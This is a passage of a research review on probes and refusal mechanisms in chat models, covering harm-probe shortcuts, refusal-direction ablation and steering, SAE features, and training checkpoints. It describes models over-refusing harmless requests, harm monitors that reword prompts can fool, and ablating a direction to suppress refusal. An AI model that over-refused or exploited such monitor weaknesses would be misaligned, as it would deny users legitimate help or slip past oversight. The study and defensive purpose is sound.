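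### Probes that fail on new datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes generalise in seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using the last layer's activation at the last token. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

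They then took probes trained on Alpaca (harmless) and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions (harmful) and tested them on unseen datasets. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly as harmless, but they recognised only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. Larger models did not help. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B recognised 42% of AdvBench, and the one on the 70-billion-parameter version recognised 17%.

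The near-zero rates probably have to do with the grammatical form of the prompts. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench, like most of Alpaca, consists of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well on its own datasets but classify almost all of AdvBench as harmless. However, these accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, so the probes may still have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

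Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same datasets. These classifiers use only how often words, and sequences of two or three words, occur in each class, with no input from the language model. Their accuracy on held-out prompts ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore enough to separate these datasets, and a probe could separate them without detecting harm itself. The comparison doesn't prove that the probes relied on vocabulary, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

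A more direct test removed the harm and kept the form. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous terms in harmful prompts, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts should have passed these cleaned versions as harmless. In a further step, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their phrasing. The table gives the percentage that probes trained with Alpaca classified correctly:

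| Model | Dataset | Original (harmful) | Cleaned (harmless) | Cleaned and paraphrased (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

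The probe on Llama 3.1 still flagged about 79% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts, but only 4% once the phrasing had changed too. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional patterns, the way harmful datasets phrase their requests. They also identify trigger words as a second cue, since the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in harmless ways.

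The evidence for trigger words is less ambiguous than the evidence for phrasing. The cleaning instructions called for similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some cleaned prompts must be close to nonsense. Paraphrasing them may have restored their meaning as well as changed their phrasing. A fuller test would also paraphrase the harmful originals. Phrasing would explain most of the probes' success if they stopped flagging those too, but if they kept flagging them, they would have learned something about content as well.

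### When a score falls far below chance

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) tested whether its probes relied on vocabulary by removing the most predictive words from the prompts. The probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models, and the paper describes such probes as sophisticated keyword counters.

The probes evidently depended on those words, but their AUROC fell surprisingly far. If the words had been the only difference between the two classes, removing them would have left the AUROC near 0.5, the level of chance. A score below 0.10 means that the probes ranked the harmless prompt above the harmful one in more than nine in ten pairs. Reversing each probe's sign would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the activations must still separate harmful from harmless prompts quite well.

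This can happen if, for example, strongly suspicious words add 5 points to the scores of the harmful prompts and mildly suspicious words add 1 point to the scores of the harmless ones. Deleting only the strong words leaves the harmful prompts at 0, below the harmless ones, so the AUROC drops from 1 to 0. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly note that a score near zero, in a test where they deliberately disturbed the activations, means that the ranking has reversed, not that the information has gone.

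To find out what remains, a researcher has to train a new probe on the altered prompts. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent relations between words, removes lexical information from the activations, trains new probes on the result and measures how much performance drops. A new harm probe could still detect traces of the deletion, such as shorter or broken sentences, so the harmless prompts should lose as many words as the harmful ones.

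### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on a single pair of datasets, which makes shortcuts especially likely. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) and malicious instructions hidden in documents. When every dataset contributed to both training and testing, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead trained the probe on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

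The probe still did far better than chance. At the usual threshold it flagged 91% of AdvBench, none of which was in its training data, but only 43% of HarmBench. More varied training data seems to make a probe less dependent on the quirks of one dataset, but the improvement is uneven.

Some of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so knowing which dataset a prompt came from was enough to label it. A classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time.

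Fomin also trained a probe on SAE features and checked how far each feature's weight depended on a single dataset. If w_j is the weight of feature j in the full probe and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out, its retention is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A feature whose weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.25. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights, or 28%, were shortcuts.

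That percentage is only a rough guide, since it ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cutoff. For Gemma 3 27B, it was 44% at the same cutoff of 0.5. A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. For example, if only one dataset contains attempts to extract a password, a feature that detects them will lose weight when that dataset is left out. When Fomin removed the 14 features, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the drop on new datasets.

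### The probe's cue and the model's cue

A probe plays no part in the model's computation. It may learn the direction u + v because harm (u) and alarming words (v) occurred together in the researcher's data, even if the model's refusals depend on u alone. A probe could also detect harm accurately in a model that refuses because a prompt names a particular group.

Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction, concluding that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use this understanding. They asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The conclusion is plausible, but these are the original datasets, in which wording correlates with harm, so the cleaned prompts would have been a harder test.

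*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), a study of 15 chat models, gives a better example. One prompt asked for four synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. Llama 3 8B answered, but the word "murder" set off a false alarm in a detector that compared the model's activation at the end of the request with average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Gemma 3 12B was misled by the word and refused, although the same kind of detector on Gemma did not flag the prompt.

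The detector's score also depends on which token it reads. When Mishra and colleagues moved the detector to the last token before Gemma's reply, it flagged the prompt, which Gemma had refused. Across the 15 models, they measured how well the score separated harmful prompts that a model refused from those it answered. The median AUROC was 0.71 at the end of the request and 0.90 just before the reply. When they compared only prompts that the same number of other models had refused, the figures were 0.59 and 0.76. A probe placed just before the reply therefore partly reads the model's decision to refuse, which a researcher could mistake for an estimate of harm.

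A probe that reads only one token can also miss what the model has encoded at other tokens. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that probes at the final token missed many jailbreaks even though evidence of harm was readable at earlier tokens.

### Do better-controlled probes generalise?

If the training data caused the shortcuts, better data should reduce them. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with 450 pairs of requests. Both members of a pair have the same topic and a similar form, but one asks for something harmful and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malware instead of deploying it. Schwarz compared probes with classifiers that see only counts of words or short strings of characters. The table gives AUROCs for the main set of 70 pairs, next to those on an ordinary test of harmful and harmless prompts:

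| Classifier | Training data | Ordinary test | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on five models | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Word or character counts | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Probes on three models | Matched pairs | not applicable | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word or character counts | Matched pairs | not applicable | 0.954–0.955 |

The probes and the counts did almost equally well on the ordinary test. On the matched pairs, the counts fell nearly to chance while the probes kept part of their ability, so the probes had learned something besides vocabulary. They gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs, but at the threshold chosen on the ordinary data, they also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests. A probe for u + v would behave this way because it detects the difference in harm, but the topic already pushes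 both requests over the threshold.

Probes trained on the matched pairs did much better, reaching 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. But a word-count classifier trained on the same pairs also reached 0.95 (last row of the table), so the harmful and legitimate requests must still differ in vocabulary even though their topics match. The difference may be in verbs such as "deploy" and "analyse".

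Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence that probes can generalise. In their original data, the item numbers attached to the prompts correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test sets. After fixing both problems, they trained new probes on four models and applied them unchanged to 800 prompts from an outside source, half of them harmful. The probes' AUROC was between 0.873 and 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a word-count classifier. All 800 prompts came from one dataset, so the probes could not have succeeded by recognising which dataset a prompt belonged to.

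Mishra and colleagues used a harder test with a stronger baseline. They assembled 2,248 reworded requests whose wording suggested the wrong answer, including harmful requests with a persuasive justification and harmless ones with a violent word added. Linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.75 for word-count classifiers. A classifier trained on the same examples reached 0.794 using sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate small model that summarise a text's meaning. The probes were better by 0.11 on the persuasive prompts but had little advantage on the others. If a small outside model can recognise harm about as well, we can learn little from a probe's success about what is special in the model under study.

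These tests still don't fully separate harm from vocabulary. That requires versions of the same request in all four combinations:

| | Plain words | Alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | s₀₀ | s₀₁ |
| Harmful | s₁₀ | s₁₁ |

If each s is the average score of the prompts in that cell, then

effect of harm = ½ [(s₁₀ − s₀₀) + (s₁₁ − s₀₁)]

effect of words = ½ [(s₀₁ − s₀₀) + (s₁₁ − s₁₀)]

For the probe in the earlier example, the four scores are 0, 4, 1 and 5, which gives an effect of 1 for harm and 4 for words. *Disentangling goal and framing for detecting LLM jailbreaks* uses a similar design, with prompts that vary the goal of a request and its framing separately. To study demographic shortcuts, a researcher would replace the two columns with prompts that do and do not name a group.

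### Using a probe to study a fine-tune

To find out what safety training changed, a researcher should apply the same probe design to the checkpoints from before and after the training, using the same prompts, chat template, layer and token. A probe that relies on vocabulary is nearly useless for this comparison because both checkpoints receive the same words. When Wang and colleagues compared probes on base models and their instruction-tuned versions, the share of AdvBench prompts that the probes caught differed by only one to five percentage points, and neither version was consistently higher.

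It helps to use two probes. One is trained on the earlier checkpoint and applied unchanged to the later one, as Cao and colleagues did, and the other is retrained on the later checkpoint. Together they distinguish three cases:

| Unchanged probe on the later checkpoint | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as before | As accurate as before | The encoding of harm is largely intact, so a change in refusal points to a readout change |
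| Less accurate | As accurate as before | The information is still there, but its encoding has moved |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | The model encodes the distinction less clearly |

A probe trained on a base model often still works after the model is fine-tuned, without retraining the probe. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.9885 for probes from base models applied to versions fine-tuned to communicate in ciphers.

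To detect a demographic shortcut, researchers can measure how much a group's name affects the unchanged probe's output before and after safety training. If that effect grows while the effect of harm stays the same, the model's estimate of harm may have come to depend more on the name. A probe retrained on balanced prompts could hide this change because it would learn to ignore the name.

Two controls help with interpreting the scores. A word-count classifier trained on the same prompts shows how well vocabulary alone can solve the task. A random-label control checks whether information has leaked from the training set to the test set, for instance through repeated prompts. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 200 prompts perfectly, even a meaningless one. The researcher therefore shuffles the labels, retrains the probe and tests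 it on held-out prompts. Li and colleagues require the AUROC to be within 0.05 of 0.5, and a higher score suggests leakage. This control cannot detect whether the original probe relies on alarming words rather than harm, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with both.

Finally, only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm and found that steering or ablating along their dominant shared direction reduced harmful output. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that if ablating one direction has no effect, the model may still depend on the information, because other directions may carry it too. The remedy is to train a new probe after each ablation and remove its direction as well, until no new probe succeeds.

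Removing that many directions can hurt performance whichever ones are chosen, so the effect has to be compared with that of removing the same number of random directions. In a small model trained to judge whether a count was odd or even, removing the probes' directions cut performance by 71%, while removing random ones cut it by 2%. On a bracket-matching task, the drops were 92% and 42%, which means that much of the loss came from deleting a third of the activation's dimensions, regardless of which ones.

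The choice of intervention also matters. Li and colleagues ranked prompts by how strongly each of three methods affected the model's behaviour. The ranking from attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, was almost unrelated to the other two, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.05. Yet although the methods failed this agreement test, interventions in a separate check changed refusal rates by 71 percentage points in Llama and 46 in Gemma. Disagreement about individual prompts therefore doesn't rule out a large overall causal effect, but it does make any single method a poor guide to which prompts a direction affects most.

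## What does a model respond to when it refuses?

The best-known way to control refusal from inside a model is to change its activations along a direction that Arditi and colleagues computed in 2024. Ablating this direction largely stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Neither result shows what in a request triggers refusal. A model that refuses because a request is harmful and one that refuses because it contains an alarming word could both have such a direction and respond to these interventions in the same way. Later studies have therefore examined what raises the activation along the refusal direction.

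### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues computed a difference of means at each layer and at each token of the fixed text that follows a user's request, then tested all the resulting directions on separate prompts and chose one per model. Ablating the chosen direction had to suppress refusal of harmful requests while barely changing the output on harmless ones, and adding it had to produce refusals. They scored the replies by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and by using a classifier, Llama Guard, to judge whether the text was safe.

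This procedure selects for control over refusal, not for a link to any particular cue. If x is the activation and r̂ the refusal direction, the refusal signal is

s = r̂ · x = f(harm, wording, group name, …)

Ablation sets s to zero for every prompt and steering raises it for every prompt, so both experiments can come out the same whatever f is. Similarly, cutting the wire to a smoke alarm's siren silences it whether the detector reacts to smoke or to steam. To find out which one the detector reacts to, you would have to expose it to each separately.

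*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) sketches refusal as a three-stage process. The early and middle layers compute whether to refuse, the middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers produce refusal text if that signal is strong. The 2024 experiments intervened on the second stage, but a shortcut would be in the first.

### Harm and refusal at two different tokens

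In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed the fixed template text that follows a request in the prompt, and chat models refused far fewer harmful requests. The models had still received the whole request, so they may compute whether to refuse while processing the template text. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply.

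Most prompts can't distinguish harm from refusal, because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The informative prompts are the mistakes. Zhao and colleagues computed an average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered, then checked which average the mistakes were closer to:

| Kind of request | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the prompt |
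|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Closer to harmful, refused requests | Closer to harmless, answered requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Closer to harmless, answered requests | Closer to harmful, refused requests |

At the last token of the request, the model's activations group by whether the request is harmful, but by the end of the prompt they group by whether the model is about to refuse or comply. Zhao and colleagues also examined neighbouring tokens, but they found the grouping by harm in every model only at the last token of the request.

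If this is right, a model that over-refuses often encodes the request as harmless and refuses anyway, so the error would be in how it reads out that encoding. The prompt about "murdering" synonyms in the previous section fits this pattern, because Gemma refused it even though a detector at the end of the request did not flag it. But checking only which average a request is closer to is a coarse measure. An alarming word could move a harmless request two-fifths of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one, and the request would still count as closer to the harmless average. A shift of that size might be enough to cause the refusal.

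Zhao and colleagues point out another explanation, that the model's estimate of harm might change between the two tokens and become wrong. The activations at the end of the prompt would then still group by estimated harm, and there would be no separate encoding of refusal.

### The reply-inversion test

To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues used steering. They computed a harmfulness direction, again as a difference of means, at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) also finds that harm and refusal have separable directions, in both the prompt and the reply.

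Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusal alone cannot show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different words. They added a question to each request: could it cause harm? The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Their conference slides give an example of each kind:

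| Request | Without steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer both ways. Adding it produced "Certainly", which would not happen if it only made the model more likely to refuse. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this direction changes how the model perceives the request, while the refusal direction mostly triggers words of refusal without changing that perception.

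Readers objected to the second half of that conclusion because the "refusal rate" in this test is the share of replies that say "No", and a model that says "No" here is answering the question rather than refusing to. Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making certain words more likely.

For the bomb request, adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No". The model is unlikely to have stopped seeing the bomb as harmful, so the direction probably just makes it more likely to say "No". If so, the unchanged "No" for the cake is uninformative, because the direction would have promoted that word even if the model had come to see the cake as dangerous. Neutral labels for the two answers, such as A and B, would remove the ambiguity.

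The evidence for the harmfulness direction is also less consistent than the examples suggest. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated this kind of test on newer models. Adding a harm direction flipped 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result did not hold up in a stricter version that compared the harm direction with a random vector of equal size, where the harm direction flipped no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe".

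A model may not have a single harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that the direction varies with the category of risk, while refusal directions are more alike across categories. A direction averaged over many kinds of harm could therefore miss what a model encodes about hateful requests in particular.

### How much of the refusal direction is new?

All these results describe finished chat models. Reblitz-Richardson also studied training, starting by comparing the base model of OLMo 3 7B with the final chat model. OLMo was chosen because its developer released checkpoints from the whole training process. For each model, Reblitz-Richardson computed a difference of means from 400 prompts of each kind, at layer 16 and at the template token where the assistant's turn begins.

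The two directions had a cosine of 0.155. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.012. Real activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, which makes accidental overlap more likely, but 95% of random directions with the same pattern of variation stayed below 0.070. So the base model contains a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, this precursor settled into a stable direction but did not move closer to the eventual refusal direction, and the cosine between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

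Noise is unlikely to explain the low value. Reblitz-Richardson computed each direction from separate halves of the prompts, and the resulting directions agreed almost perfectly (reliability 0.99). Arditi and colleagues had found that the refusal direction already exists in base models, but in OLMo 3, at least, most of it comes from later training.

The model's representation of moral content developed differently. Reblitz-Richardson computed one direction from each of three datasets of moral and neutral texts, including fables and everyday ethical judgements. The three directions span what the paper calls the moral subspace. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, this subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its fully trained form, and by the end of pretraining the similarity was 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity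 to 0.757, where it stayed through the later stages of training.

Reblitz-Richardson compares the 0.155 for refusal with the 0.999 for moral content. A fairer comparison is with 0.757, because 0.999 describes a change within pretraining, while 0.155 describes a change across the fine-tuning that followed. The gap is still wide, but the two measurements also come from different tokens. The moral directions come from ordinary text, which a base model handles well, while the refusal direction comes from a template token that has little meaning for a base model. Some of what looks new about refusal may therefore be the chat format.

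Steering experiments also show the same change. In a 2026 technical report on 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace computed harm directions throughout training and added some of them to the final chat model. Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly produced nonsense. Those from late pretraining shifted refusal modestly, and those from any checkpoint after fine-tuning shifted it far more. Pretraining evidently supplies a usable harm direction, and later training makes refusal much more sensitive to harm.

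### What the refusal signal depends on in OLMo 3

If OLMo 3 already encodes moral content when safety training begins, its refusals could depend on all of that content or on only a small part. Comparing directions doesn't show which. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.10 between the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgement (approval or disapproval), but chance alone could produce a cosine of up to 0.41. Unrelated directions can overlap this much because activations at the token before the reply vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 40 at tokens in the request. A strong link is therefore unlikely, but the comparison could easily miss a weaker one.

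Reblitz-Richardson therefore used activation patching on 42 pairs of matched requests. In a typical pair, one request asks for help embezzling from an employer and the other for help managing the employer's money honestly. Patching activations from one request into the run of the other changes both the refusal signal and the judgement signal. Restricting the patch to k directions of moral content shows how much of each change those directions carry:

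R(k) = change from patching only k moral directions / change from patching everything

If the full patch lowers the refusal signal by 10 units and a patch of three moral directions lowers it by 2.7, then R(3) = 0.27. The results for OLMo 3 were:

| Moral directions patched | Transfer to moral judgement | Transfer to refusal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
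| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |

Random directions transferred almost nothing. As the patch included more moral content, the judgement signal kept growing, while the refusal signal levelled off at about a quarter. Patching the harm direction alone transferred 0.33 of the refusal effect, at least as much as patching all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo 3 depends on a narrow perception of harm and does not depend on most of the moral content that the model encodes.

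The second part of this conclusion has better support than the first. If the harm direction carries 0.33 of the effect, about two-thirds of the difference between the paired requests reaches the refusal signal by some other route. Some of that could be a response to wording, because the pairs differ in more than harm. The honest version of an embezzlement request, for example, has to mention honesty or record-keeping. Maruyama and Pace's steering results also suggest that harm is only one input. Adding harm directions raised the refusal rate steeply, sometimes until the model refused nearly every prompt, but subtracting them lowered it only modestly from a baseline of about 31%.

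The result is also statistically uncertain. The difference in moral-subspace transfer between judgement and refusal was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so it could be zero. Reblitz-Richardson had predicted this before the experiment and estimated that about 140 pairs would settle it. In defence of the result, the paper notes that the interval for refusal at 16 directions ends at 0.41, well below the 0.66 for judgement, but it does not give a margin of error for the 0.66.

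The 42 pairs combine an original set of 23 with a replication of 19. The refusal curve had a similar shape in both sets, although the new pairs alone were inconclusive. Both analyses used the same judgement measurements, so the replication did not retest the judgement curve. In the original set, patching the harm direction moved the refusal signal by 0.026, barely above 0.024, the smallest change the experiment could reliably detect.

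These numbers measure a signal inside the model, not actual refusals. In a separate test, Reblitz-Richardson gave OLMo 3 requests whose intent worsened over five levels, from planning a household budget to laundering money. From the most benign level to the most harmful, the model refused about 0, 17, 0, 17 and 17% of requests, and each 17% may be a single refusal out of six. The model's refusals barely tracked intent on these requests. Reblitz-Richardson would expect this result if refusal depends on surface signs of harm, but with so few refusals it is hard to check that the internal signal predicts behaviour.

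OLMo 3 refused 62 of 100 other harmful requests. After Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction for moral judgement at one layer, it refused those 62 and 12 more. Removing random directions changed nothing. Moral judgement may therefore affect refusal after all, although the paper leaves open whether the removed direction represents moral judgement or something closer to the decision whether to refuse.

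Removing the refusal direction in the same way raised refusal to 78%, whereas removing it usually lowers refusal. It turned 33 answers into refusals and 17 refusals into answers. Reblitz-Richardson notes that removing a direction at one layer differs from altering the weights so that the model can't write along it. Someone who only removed the direction at one layer could have drawn the wrong conclusion about what it does.

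The refusal signal also comes from many components, so there is no single one to examine. The strongest attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, accounted for 11.7% of the heads' measured effect on the signal, and it took 67 heads to account for 80%. None of the ten strongest heads simply passed on information about harm.

### Other models give different answers

Reblitz-Richardson ran similar patching experiments on two other chat models. The table shows how much of each effect passed through the moral subspace, with the harm direction alone for comparison:

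| Model | Refusal | Moral judgement | Refusal, harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

In Llama, refusal depended on moral content about as broadly as moral judgement did. Llama refused nine of ten harmful requests in a baseline test, so its refusals are easier to study than OLMo 3's. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated refusal in Llama, the accuracy of its moral judgements fell from 75% to 60%, while random ablations left it almost unchanged. In OLMo 3, ablating refusal barely affected moral judgement.

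The result for Qwen is unresolved. Its refusal signal responded to more than the harm direction, but the difference between refusal and judgement across 19 pairs was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero.

For the fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the evidence is only correlational. At the last token of the request, the refusal and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977, but Reblitz-Richardson had built them from overlapping sets of prompts, so they were bound to be similar. In the model's written reasoning, where the overlap was smaller, the similarity was 0.49, compared with 0.13 between the refusal direction and the direction for moral content unrelated to harm.

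The result also depends on the layer. The Llama figures come from layer 12. At layer 16, patching in harmful content raised Llama's refusal signal, but patching it out had no measurable effect, although it did lower the signal at earlier layers. The refusal was apparently determined before layer 16, so testing only that layer would have led to the wrong conclusion that removing the harm from a request doesn't matter.

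These differences limit what we can infer about one model from another. If refusal in OLMo 3 depends on little more than harm, a group's name could affect it only by raising the harm signal or through some route that the patching did not identify. In Llama, the name could also act through other moral content, such as fairness or respect. The models differ in data, architecture and training, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these produced the broader dependence in Llama.

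### Features upstream of refusal

The harm direction and the moral subspace both start from concepts that a researcher chose in advance. To look for causes of refusal without naming them first, Lee, Breck and Arditi used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Gemma 2 2B and ranked its features with a gradient, which measures how much a small change in an early activation would change a later quantity. If s is the refusal signal at layer 15, xₜ the activation at token t in layer 5 and dᵢ the vector of feature i, the feature's score is

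scoreᵢ = Σₜ (∂s/∂xₜ) · dᵢ

A high score means that adding a little of the feature to the prompt's tokens would raise the refusal signal. Lee, Breck and Arditi computed the scores for three harmless requests they wrote to be borderline. One asked for a strategy for hugging a person, and its top feature was for sexual content. Another asked about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, and its high-scoring features included one for infectious disease. The third asked about getting paid by a client, and its high-scoring features included one for scams.

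Gemma answered all three requests normally. When the researchers added one of these features at layer 5, Gemma refused, usually for a reason that matched the feature. With the sexual content feature, it declined to produce sexually explicit material. With the infectious disease feature, it warned of a dangerous pathogen. Misreading a request in the early layers can be enough to cause over-refusal.

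The experiment shows what could cause a refusal, but not what actually does, because the features had to be added artificially and the three requests are a tiny, hand-picked sample. The reasons given in the refusals are also poor evidence of the cause. As a reader of the study pointed out, a model may commit to refusing before it generates a justification. Automatic labels can mislead as well. One high-scoring feature had a label about protests and law enforcement, but it was most active on words related to death.

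In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied requests that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B do refuse. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they searched for the features with the greatest causal effect on refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and the researchers called these refusal features. They called the rest harm features, assuming that these features encode particular subjects such as violence or drugs.

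They then tested whether harm features drive refusal features. They reversed the harm features' activations and measured how far the refusal features weakened at the end of the prompt:

suppression = (activation before − activation after) / activation before

| Model | Suppression from harm features | Suppression from random features | Fall in probability of opening with "I", harm features | Same, random features |
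|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The last two columns use the word "I" as a sign of refusal, because refusals often begin with "I cannot" or "I am sorry". By both measures, harm features act upstream of refusal features, which agrees with the separation Zhao and colleagues reported. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash and colleagues, 2026) later searched the same two models and also found sets of features that refusal depends on.

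The control in this experiment is weaker than it looks. Yeo and colleagues chose the harm features from the ten features in each layer most similar to the refusal direction, but the random features did not resemble that direction. Reversing any feature that resembles the refusal direction might weaken refusal, whether or not the feature concerns harm, so the comparison should have included equally similar features on unrelated subjects. The search would also miss a feature that detects harm, or a group's name, but points in another direction.

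It is also unclear whether the harm features encode harm. Yeo and colleagues observe that the most influential features tend to match the words on which they are active. A feature active on "bomb" could represent the danger of a request or just the word, and we could only distinguish the two by testing the feature on harmless sentences about bombs. The SAEs were also trained on base models. Yeo and colleagues checked that they work on the chat versions, but they may still lack features for something that safety training created.

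### Few of the top features concern harm

The most recent decomposition suggests that the refusal direction is a mixture. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied Gemma 2 9B, which refuses harmful requests and tends to refuse questions about itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. Using ten prompts of each kind and ten neutral questions, they fitted one direction at layer 20 that separates harmful from neutral prompts and another that separates questions about the model from neutral ones. The cosine between the two directions was 0.252, so they are mostly different.

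To test whether the two kinds of refusal also work differently, Khindkar and Povarova ablated the 250 SAE features most associated with each contrast. Ablating the first set cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating the second set cut refusal of questions about the model from 100% to 35% and left refusal of harmful requests at 95%. Scoring with a stricter judge showed that many of the lost refusals in the second case had become evasive replies, so the ablation barely changed how often the model disclosed anything.

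Khindkar and Povarova then looked up automatic descriptions of the 15 top-ranked features for each contrast. For the harmful prompts, these fell into five groups:

| Subject of the feature | Number |
|---|---|
| Harm, such as illegal drug deals or warnings about medication | 3 |
| Related fields, such as biology procedures, programming and security credentials | 4 |
| Patterns of discourse | 4 |
| The model itself or its policies | 1 |
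| Other | 3 |

Only three of the 15 features concern harm directly. The ranking reflects how much more active a feature was on harmful prompts than on neutral ones, and the two sets of prompts differ in much more than harm. The harmful prompts ask for things like detailed instructions for making sarin, and the neutral ones ask about the speed of light or the capital of Australia. Features for chemistry and for instructions would rank highly even if they had nothing to do with refusal, so the ranking doesn't show that Gemma refuses because a request looks technical or has a certain form.

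The ablations removed 250 features at a time, so they don't show whether refusal depended on the three about harm, the four about related fields or some of the other 235. At layer 9, the top features for harmful prompts were mostly about procedures, including step-by-step guides and do-it-yourself projects. Ablating 250 features there had almost no effect on refusal, so refusal did not noticeably depend on the model's encoding of the requests' form at that layer.

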